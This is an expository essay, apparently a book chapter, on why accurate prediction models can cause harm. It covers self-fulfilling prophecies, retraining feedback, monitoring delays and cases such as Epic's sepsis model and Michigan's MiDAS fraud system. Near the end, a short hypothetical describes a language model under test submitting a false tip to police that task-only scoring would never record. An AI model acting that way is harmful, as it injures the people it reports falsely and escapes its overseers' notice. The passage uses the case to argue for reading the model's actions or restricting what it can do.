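van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and keeps the therapy for patients with the best chances. But fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner, also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

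Invented figures show what happens to the model's record.

| | Patients | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |

The new policy causes 200 additional deaths within six months. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above patients who die, still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because more of the patients with fast-growing tumours now die and the model already ranked them lower.

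The heart attack example works the other way. Suppose the hospital also has 1,000 unflagged patients with a 10% risk. Treating the flagged patients prevents 200 heart attacks and lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60, because it brings the two groups' risks closer together. If the hospital withdrew the algorithm because its AUC fell, it would end a successful programme.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when each of these things happens in a simple setting. There are two kinds of patient, and the hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody. It now uses the model to treat only one kind, while the mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment has changed, the change in AUC reveals whether that group is doing better or worse.

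| Old policy | New policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Stop treating patients at low risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with a good chance of a good outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Stop treating patients with a poor chance of a good outcome | Harm | Benefit |

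A model becomes a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy in two of these situations. In the first, the hospital withdraws a helpful treatment from patients with a poor outlook, as in the radiotherapy example. In the second, it gives high-risk patients a treatment that makes them worse. The second should be less common, because regulators usually require evidence that a treatment helps on average, though such a treatment may still harm some groups.

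These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so a very accurate model can be just as harmful as a poor one. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. This could happen even when the treatment's effect differed little between the two groups.

Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in the old records, 40% of the patients with a score of 40% had heart attacks. If the model is still calibrated after deployment, 40% of such patients have heart attacks, so the hospital either treats them as before or has changed their treatment without changing their risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that one of these must be true for every kind of patient in their setting, and conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

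That conclusion is a little too strong. If a hospital stops giving patients a treatment that doesn't work, their survival stays the same but they avoid its side effects. Real scores also group many kinds of patient together, so benefits to some and harms to others could cancel out. But good calibration after deployment is no evidence that a model has reduced the risk it predicts.

The harm can also become harder to discover over time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, doctors won't find out when the machine has improved enough to be worth using for these patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prophecy can make it harder to learn even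 when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death doesn't show whether the treatment would have worked.

van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors get the model, and researchers compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing patients before and after deployment is easier, but other changes at the hospital could explain the difference. They also criticise American and European regulators for guidance on monitoring medical AI that focuses mainly on whether predictions stay accurate.

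### Retraining on altered outcomes

When a model's predictions stop matching outcomes, analysts often retrain it on the latest data. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses a three-round example to show how retraining can undo the model's benefits.

In the first round there is no algorithm, and half of the people have a bad outcome. Analysts train a model on those records. In the second round, staff act on everyone whose predicted risk is above one half. The action always works, and the share of bad outcomes falls to about 1/33. (The formula printed with the example implies about 22%, but the sequence is the same.)

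The analysts then retrain the model on the second round's records, in which none of the people at highest risk had a bad outcome. The new model rates these people as safe, so staff leave them alone in the third round, and the share of bad outcomes returns to one half. Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records for a similar reason, except that there the protection came from doctors' usual care.

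Retraining once more would restore the good model, because nobody acted in the third round and its records show people's true risk. If the analysts always retrained on the latest round alone, the people at highest risk would be protected only in alternate rounds.

Leaving the old model in place can cause the opposite error. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses "zombie predictions", which come from models trained before an organisation adopted measures that reduced the risk. These models may overestimate the risk people face now.

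For an algorithm meant as an alarm, the useful quantity is the risk if nobody responds to it. Boeken and colleagues write it as

E[Y | X, do(D = 0)]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information about the person, and do(D = 0) means nobody uses the algorithm. They prove that this quantity can't be determined from data collected while the algorithm is in use without an experiment or further assumptions. An organisation may be able to estimate it if it also records what staff did, and if those actions fully account for the algorithm's effect. A hospital that keeps only predictions and outcomes couldn't do this.

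*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which would weaken the feedback. But if a hospital acts on nearly every high-risk prediction, it will have few uninfluenced outcomes for the patients it most needs to learn about.

Repeated retraining does sometimes settle down. Let G(θ) be the model that analysts get by retraining on the data that arise under model θ. Perdomo and his co-authors showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, any two models θ and φ satisfy

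‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

The number ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. For the penalty on errors, β measures how sensitive the slope is to changes in the data, and γ measures how sharply the penalty curves. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains.

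The three-round example never settles because treatment depends on a risk threshold. Raising someone's predicted risk from just below one half to just above it moves them from no protection to complete protection, so a tiny change in the model can produce a large change in outcomes.

A stable model can also be bad. If the cancer centre retrained its model, the new version would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would keep refusing them radiotherapy. The predictions would be accurate every year, but 200 of every 1,000 patients would die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy.

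Missing outcomes make retraining even less reliable. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines the two problems. The 2020 result assumes that analysts see everyone's outcomes after each deployment, but a lender sees only whether the people it accepted repaid.

In lending terms, their proof uses an example in which every applicant would repay, 90% rent their homes, and 10% own them. The lender's model has a single weight, which can't be negative. A larger weight raises the predicted chance of repayment for owners and lowers it for renters. With any weight above zero, the lender accepts only owners. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. If that maximum is 4, the model predicts a 2% chance that a renter would repay.

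If everyone's outcomes had been observed, the best weight would have been zero. The error is therefore as large as the model allows, even though nobody in the example changed their behaviour in response to the model. The model is also too simple to express that everyone repays, so the example proves that large errors are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the refused applicants in the data and giving each one a range of possible repayment probabilities. The lender then trains the model against the worst case within those ranges. They prove a limit on how far this model can be from the stable one that full information would produce.

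Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market in which the lender's decisions changed applicants' credit scores. After 400 rounds of retraining, the ranges for refused applicants were only about 8 percentage points wide on average, and the method came closer to the fully informed lender's model than any rival method did. But the ranges depend on a limit on how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, and the lender can't learn that limit from accepted applicants alone. In one test, they estimate it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so the lender would still need something like a lottery.

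### Correct predictions and useful decisions

An accurate prediction is enough for a good decision when people already know what their action will do. Raji and colleagues borrow the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. People know that umbrellas keep them dry, so they only need a good forecast of rain. A school counsellor who knows that a student is likely to drop out still has to find something that will help.

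Suppose a school can tutor 100 students. One group has a 60% risk of dropping out, which tutoring would reduce to 58%. Another has a 30% risk, which tutoring would reduce to 15%. Tutoring 100 students from the first group would prevent two dropouts, and tutoring 100 from the second would prevent 15. If the school tutored the students with the highest risk scores, it would choose the first group, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

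The school could still have good reasons to help the students at highest risk, such as a duty to those who are worst off. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit, because measuring benefit usually requires an experiment. Raji and colleagues want organisations to make this choice openly, not by default when they adopt a risk score. They add that if the available help does little for the people who need it most, improving the help may be better than improving the targeting.

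### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin used a dropout warning system in its public schools from 2012 to 2023. It combined more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, including test scores, absences and family income, to predict whether they would finish high school on time. It then labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of students received the high-risk label each year, and the state advised schools to attend to them first.

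Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with the students' actual outcomes. Nearly 97% of the students rated low risk graduated on time, as did 83% of those rated moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high risk. The AUC was 0.80. The system worked fairly well by the usual standards of outcome reasoning.

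The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues consider this harmless because schools used the scores to rank students, and the ranking was broadly right. But the size of the error differed by race. Among students with an actual graduation chance of about 80%, white students scored around 35% and non-white students closer to 60%. A school that followed the scores would have helped the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

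The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students. Students just on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike, but only those on one side receive the more serious label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label appeared to raise it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

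These results are compatible with both no benefit and a large one. A gain of 5 points would be roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The researchers had records on more than 200,000 students but could use only those near a cut-off for this comparison, so it can't show whether the label helped students far from the cut-off, including those at greatest risk.

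If the labels had no effect, it would be hard to find out why. According to Liu and colleagues, the state didn't prescribe how schools should respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Schools may have ignored the warnings or acted on them in ways that didn't work.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Adding facts about a student to the characteristics of the student's school and district improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. The researchers argue that directing help to students in struggling schools would have raised graduation rates by at least as much, at lower cost. They assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they caution against applying their argument to places unlike Wisconsin.

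### A pretrial score in Dane County

Another Wisconsin study tested a risk score with a randomised trial. In Dane County, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and about eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in only half of the cases, chosen at random.

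In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the score, and by the score alone. They used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. They counted a decision as wrong if it required bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new offence.

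Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, decisions made without it differed from what it would have been in 284 of 943 cases (30%), compared with 232 of 948 (24%) when judges saw it. But the share of wrong decisions didn't change significantly.

The score alone decided no cases, so the trial could give only a range for how it would have performed. That range was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have led to more unnecessary demands for bail than the judges made. The judges are the better choice for anyone who considers an unnecessary demand for bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

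In the New York simulation, by contrast, an algorithm did better than judges. That algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas the Dane County score is a simple formula, and the two studies measured different outcomes. Neither result is enough to conclude that algorithms are generally better or worse than judges.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that the score had some influence on decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But 28% of all the people in the group with scores were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The report also found no significant effect on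 missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

They suggest two possible explanations. The score may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have changed the outcome only for those people.

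This also reveals a weakness in counting right and wrong decisions. The interim analysis counts bail as the right decision for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would also offend after paying bail. A judge could therefore make more "correct" decisions without preventing any crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only what people would do on a signature bond, because including what they would do after paying bail would require stronger assumptions.

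### Corrections that arrive too late

The Dane County trial began in mid-2017, and its final report appeared in January 2024. Even a careful evaluation can arrive too late to be useful if arrests, laws or the score have changed in the meantime.

Adaptability, Rodu and Baiocchi's second condition, requires people to observe the outcomes, find the fault and correct it while the world is still similar enough for the correction to help. If conditions change faster than that, each prediction is a one-off guess about a new situation, and knowing how wrong the last one was doesn't help improve the next.

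In one example, a forecaster of US presidential elections underestimates a party by 3 points because its supporters care unusually strongly about one issue. The forecaster then adds 3 points for that party at the next election. If voters have moved on to other concerns by then, the new forecast for the party will be 3 points too high. More computing power wouldn't help, because the forecaster has only one national result to learn from before conditions change again.

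Rodu and Baiocchi say that a problem also commonly fails this condition when use of the algorithm changes how outcomes arise. They cite well-known ideas from policy, including Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that patterns observed under one policy may not continue under a new one, because people change their behaviour in response.

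Both problems can affect a lender's score. If applicants learn that the lender rewards people with several old credit cards, some will keep cards open to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* warns against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. The heart attack example supports that warning, since the patients aren't trying to influence their scores.

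A problem can satisfy adaptability even when predictions affect outcomes. If people respond only mildly, repeated retraining can reach a stable model. But fast retraining alone isn't enough to satisfy the condition. In the three-round example, the analysts corrected the model as soon as they had new data, and the correction left the people at highest risk unprotected. A useful correction has to come in time and account for how people responded to the last prediction.

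Wisconsin retrained its dropout models every year, but always on old data. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the most recent students with known graduation outcomes. None of them had been in middle school during a pandemic. If that model made serious mistakes, the full evidence would not have been available until the 2020–21 eighth-graders were due to graduate in 2025, two years after the state stopped using the system.

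## How errors accumulate before anyone notices

While a state waits years to learn whether its dropout predictions were right, schools keep acting on new ones. The third condition, resilience, is that the people concerned can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime. Rodu and Baiocchi consider it met if the group using the algorithm has reserves that are large relative to the losses from those errors. When a wrong prediction may lead to a death or a false imprisonment, some stakeholders will tolerate no such errors unless someone can justify the algorithm in advance.

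Deployers need resilience even if they measure every outcome. A lender that follows up every loan, for example, learns of each default only after it has lent the money.

### Waiting, detecting and responding

A simple formula estimates how many errors a new fault will cause before someone corrects it:

extra errors = decisions per week × rise in error rate × recognition delay in weeks

The recognition delay is the time from the start of the fault to its correction. It includes waiting for outcomes, detecting the fault in them, and responding.

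Suppose a lender's algorithm makes 1,000 decisions a week and its error rate suddenly rises from 5% to 8%, which adds 30 errors a week. Suppose also that outcomes take 12 weeks to arrive, and that the lender then needs one week to detect the rise and four to correct the algorithm. Over those 17 weeks, the fault causes 510 extra errors.

Detection takes only a week because this lender sees the outcome of every decision. Suppose instead that it can afford to check only 50 cases a week. It wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 5%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has reached 8%. The number of cases it must check is

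n = [(1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. At 50 cases a week, that takes about eight weeks. The delay grows to 24 weeks and the total to 720 extra errors.

Checking 20 times as many cases therefore avoids 210 errors. If outcomes arrived after two weeks instead of 12, the lender would avoid 300 errors without checking more cases. The best way to shorten the delay depends on which part of it is longest.

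The lender can compare these totals with its reserves. If each error is a default that costs $5,000, 510 errors cost about $2.6 million and 720 cost $3.6 million. But if the errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, the lender's reserves don't cover those people's losses. These applicants may also have tolerated the original 50 errors a week only because they had no say.

The formula is rough because it assumes a sudden rise. A gradual rise causes fewer extra errors at first but is harder to detect. Real delays can also be longer than 24 weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". Banks add a second delay by testing software changes carefully before making them. With both delays, a bank that suspects a problem may wait six months or more to confirm it.

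### When errors are rare

Some errors are so rare that the algorithm may have made none in all the cases checked so far. The hospital with 1,000 clean cases could rule out only error rates above about 0.3%. For n clean cases, the same calculation gives an upper limit p on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 cases with no observed serious errors, the hospital could rule out error rates above 0.03%, but a rate of 0.03% would still mean about 30 serious errors among the next 100,000 patients. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones, and that someone would have noticed any error.

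Once a few errors have occurred, analysts can estimate the expected number, μ, using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly k errors is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. If k errors have been observed, the 95% interval for μ runs from the value that would give k or more errors a 2.5% chance to the value that would give k or fewer errors a 2.5% chance.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
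|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

Suppose a hospital links three deaths to its algorithm's mistakes in one year and six in the next, with 10,000 cases in each year. Even if the underlying death rate stayed the same, at least six of the nine deaths would fall in the second year about one time in four, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance.

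To detect a doubling with the same 5% and 80% standards as before, the hospital must follow enough cases to expect about nine deaths at the old rate. By then the doubling will have caused about nine more. If the old rate was one in 10,000, this takes 90,000 cases, or 90 weeks at 1,000 a week. A rarer error takes longer to detect, but the number of extra deaths stays at about nine. A hospital that can't accept nine extra deaths therefore can't rely on counting deaths to detect a doubling.

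### Cumulative-sum charts

The lender's 383-case test treats each batch of cases separately. If the error rate rises in the middle of a batch, the good results from the first half dilute the bad ones from the second. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every case and carries evidence forward. The lender could run one as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Add 15 points for each checked case that turns out to be an error, and subtract 1 point for each correct one.
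3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

These points balance when one case in 16 is an error, a rate of 6.25%, which is between the old rate of 5% and the 8% the lender wants to catch. At 5%, the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case and keeps returning to zero. At 8%, it tends to rise by 0.28 points per case. Without step 3, years of good results would produce a large negative total that new errors would have to cancel before the lender noticed anything.

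Suppose the lender checks 50 cases a week and finds 4, 5, 3, 6 and 4 errors in five successive weeks. Its running point totals at the end of each week are 14, 44, 42, 88 and 102, so a threshold of 100 triggers an alarm in the fifth week. No single week would be convincing alone, because even at the old error rate about one week in 26 would have six or more errors.

A low threshold detects faults sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows the averages for 50 checked cases a week. The last column includes the 12 weeks of waiting and the 4 weeks of responding.

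| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 8% | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 years | 5.5 weeks | 650 |
| 150 | 5.3 years | 9 weeks | 750 |
| 200 | 23 years | 12.6 weeks | 860 |

Raising the threshold by 50 points adds about 100 errors but cuts the frequency of false alarms by more than three quarters. Staff waste time investigating false alarms and may start to ignore real ones. Checking more cases reduces both errors and false alarms. If the lender checked all 1,000 cases a week with a threshold of 250, it would have a false alarm about every five years and would usually detect the rise within a week.

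Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, adapted the chart for hospitals, where treatment can hide a model's errors. They tested it on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model was trained on data from patients treated between January 2018 and May 2019. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, and the chart signaled a problem in late 2020.

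The alarm had several possible causes. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. Nobody knows when the model's predictions began to go wrong, or therefore how long the chart took to detect it. Feng and colleagues had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm.

When researchers retrained the model continually and began monitoring it in October 2020, their chart gave no alarm. The chart tracked calibration, and a model can be well calibrated while barely distinguishing patients who will be sick from those who won't. This model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

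### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Nobody can chart a model's errors until the outcomes arrive. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated the effect of this wait in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They trained a model on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They then created artificial workers and gradually weakened the link between how much a condition interfered with a worker's job and whether the worker sought treatment. By the end, the link was half as strong and the model's precision had fallen from 78% to 69%.

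A monitor raised an alarm whenever precision was more than 5 percentage points below its starting value. The first alarm came after about 10 days when outcomes were available immediately, and after about 17 days when they arrived a week late. When outcomes arrived a month late, the monitor never raised an alarm.

That last result mostly reflects the simulation's length. The simulation covered about 35 days, so a monitor that received outcomes a month late had only the first few days' outcomes by the end. In a longer simulation, the same alarm would have come on about day 40. The first alarm was also partly luck, because precision recovered for several days before falling again. Still, the simulation shows that a faster detector can't make up for the delay in receiving outcomes.

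While it waits for outcomes, an organisation can monitor the input data for changes. In the same simulation, three kinds of input monitor failed to raise a reliable alarm, because the workers' answers looked the same as before and only their connection to treatment had changed. Solozobov found the same limit with about 590,000 card transactions, after adding artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The monitors caught every change that altered the inputs but missed those that altered only the link between inputs and fraud. Real fraudsters try to cause this second kind of change by making their transactions look legitimate.

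Another method uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how often it is right. This works only while the model is calibrated, and the model loses calibration when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. In the earlier loan example, the scores of the 850 low-risk applicants implied 40 defaults. If a recession doubles defaults to 80 without changing anything on the application forms, the scores stay the same and the method still estimates 40. Solozobov notes that once calibration is lost, the estimates usually make the model look better than it is.

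Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the same idea to fill in missing outcomes temporarily. They count a loan with a 10% chance of default as 0.1 of a default and 0.9 of a repayment until the loan ends. They show that the bias in the estimates depends on the model's calibration error. In tests on real data, the method in some settings recovered the share of positive cases the model caught, but it only partly corrected the estimates of precision.

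In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between models to detect failures. They create many slightly different versions of a model, all consistent with its training data, and measure how often the versions disagree with the original on familiar cases. If the largest disagreement on a batch of new cases is unusually high by comparison, the method raises an alarm. The idea is that the versions agree where the training data settled the answer and differ on unfamiliar cases.

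Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method catches harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about the change. The method uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change that doesn't affect them. All the versions may also have learned the same outdated pattern and give the same wrong answer.

These methods can still give useful early warnings. A lender that began advertising to students would see younger applicants with lower incomes long before any of them could default. But if the monitor detects no change in the inputs, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so the lender still has to plan for the full wait for loan outcomes.

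### Epic's sepsis model

Errors can go unnoticed even when outcomes arrive quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic knew how it had performed on the company's own data, but outsiders could not easily examine it because it was proprietary.

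*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, independently checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. It also gave alerts for 18% of patients, which implies that only about one alert in eight was correct.

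Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes that were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model can predict sepsis very well once a doctor has started treating it, but by then the warning is of little use.

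Sepsis usually appears within hours or days of admission, so hospitals didn't need to wait years for these outcomes. Michigan Medicine had about 56 sepsis cases a week, and one week's cases would have been enough to estimate the share the model missed to within about 12 percentage points. Someone who compared the scores with the records could have known in early 2019 that the model was missing most cases there. Other hospitals had to make the comparison themselves or wait until 2021.

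*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the model's first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83. Michigan's result therefore didn't show how well the model performed elsewhere.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This version was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals could tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

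| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, though at least 74% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases varied across sites from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have caught far more or far fewer cases than it expected.

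The comparison probably makes the second version look a little better than it is. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using these patients' early scores. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers also counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders.

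Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. These organisations may have had reasons to keep it, such as good results with their own patients or the cost of changing. But even after someone publishes evidence of a fault, the recognition delay continues until the people using the algorithm respond.

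Nobody can calculate a number of deaths from these figures. Doctors may have caught some of the cases that the model missed, and Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether either version saved lives.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency commissioned a system called MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. MiDAS also searched six years of older claims, some from as far back as 2007 (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*).

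Some accusations arose because employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages and drawn benefits at the same time.

The accused often didn't know they needed to respond. Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a union federation's account, describes messages sent to online accounts six months or more after people had gone back to work. If they didn't reply, the system found them guilty and imposed penalties of 400% plus 12% interest. Most learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or part of their wages. An agency that counts a missing reply as fraud will record more fraud when its messages don't arrive.

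Signs of trouble appeared while MiDAS was running. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency and the judges could have seen the backlog growing, but it was an ambiguous sign because it included disputes unrelated to fraud and had started to grow before MiDAS launched. Claimants sued that year, and in the autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

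Clearer evidence came in February 2016, when state auditors reported that appeals had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) goes too far in describing this as a 92% error rate. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency hadn't given proper notice to people accused in 2014, so many couldn't have appealed in time.

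The agency then reviewed findings that nobody had appealed. By January 2017 it had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). This became the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it covers only an early part of the review. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results for October 2013 to August 2015.

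| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the 62,784 cases. Only the fraud findings were reversed. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The second row also shows that human review of the computer's findings was not enough protection. Investigators may have handled harder cases, so the difference between the rows doesn't measure how much their review helped.

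The findings made by computer alone averaged more than 400 a week, so the agency was making about 350 false findings of fraud every week, and each month before anyone checked added about 1,500. Staff could have discovered this in the first month by properly investigating 20 randomly chosen findings, of which they would have expected to reverse 17. Carr reports that when people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

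The delay also reduced what the victims could recover. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court limited the lawsuit to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). That excluded people who had lost money in the system's first 17 months. In 2022 the court allowed the remaining claimants to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding fraud cases (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*).

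About 3,000 people shared the settlement, although the agency's review covered cases involving 49,910 people. The agency had separately begun refunding $20.8 million to people after reversing the findings against them. Michigan could absorb both sums, so it was resilient if judged by the deploying group's reserves. Carr reports that some of the people it accused lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that some still fail credit checks. A refund years later doesn't restore a lost home, so resilience also has to be judged from the position of the accused.

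### Errors that nobody records

Michigan's agency had a list of fraud findings that it could have checked. A company testing an AI system may have no such list, because the system may do something that nobody thought to record as an error. For example, a language model given internet access during a test might submit a false tip to a police website.

If nobody at the company reads the record of the test, the company may learn of the tip only when the police complain. How long the company takes to recognize the error then depends on whether someone outside it notices the error and traces it back.

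If a test scores only whether a model completes its task, a false tip to the police doesn't count as an error, however many times someone repeats the test. By the rule of three, a thousand tests with no false tips would rule out a rate above 0.3% with about 95% confidence, but only if someone had checked all of them for such tips. To catch or prevent these errors, someone has to read what the model did or restrict what it can do.

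## Who judges, by which measure, and with what data

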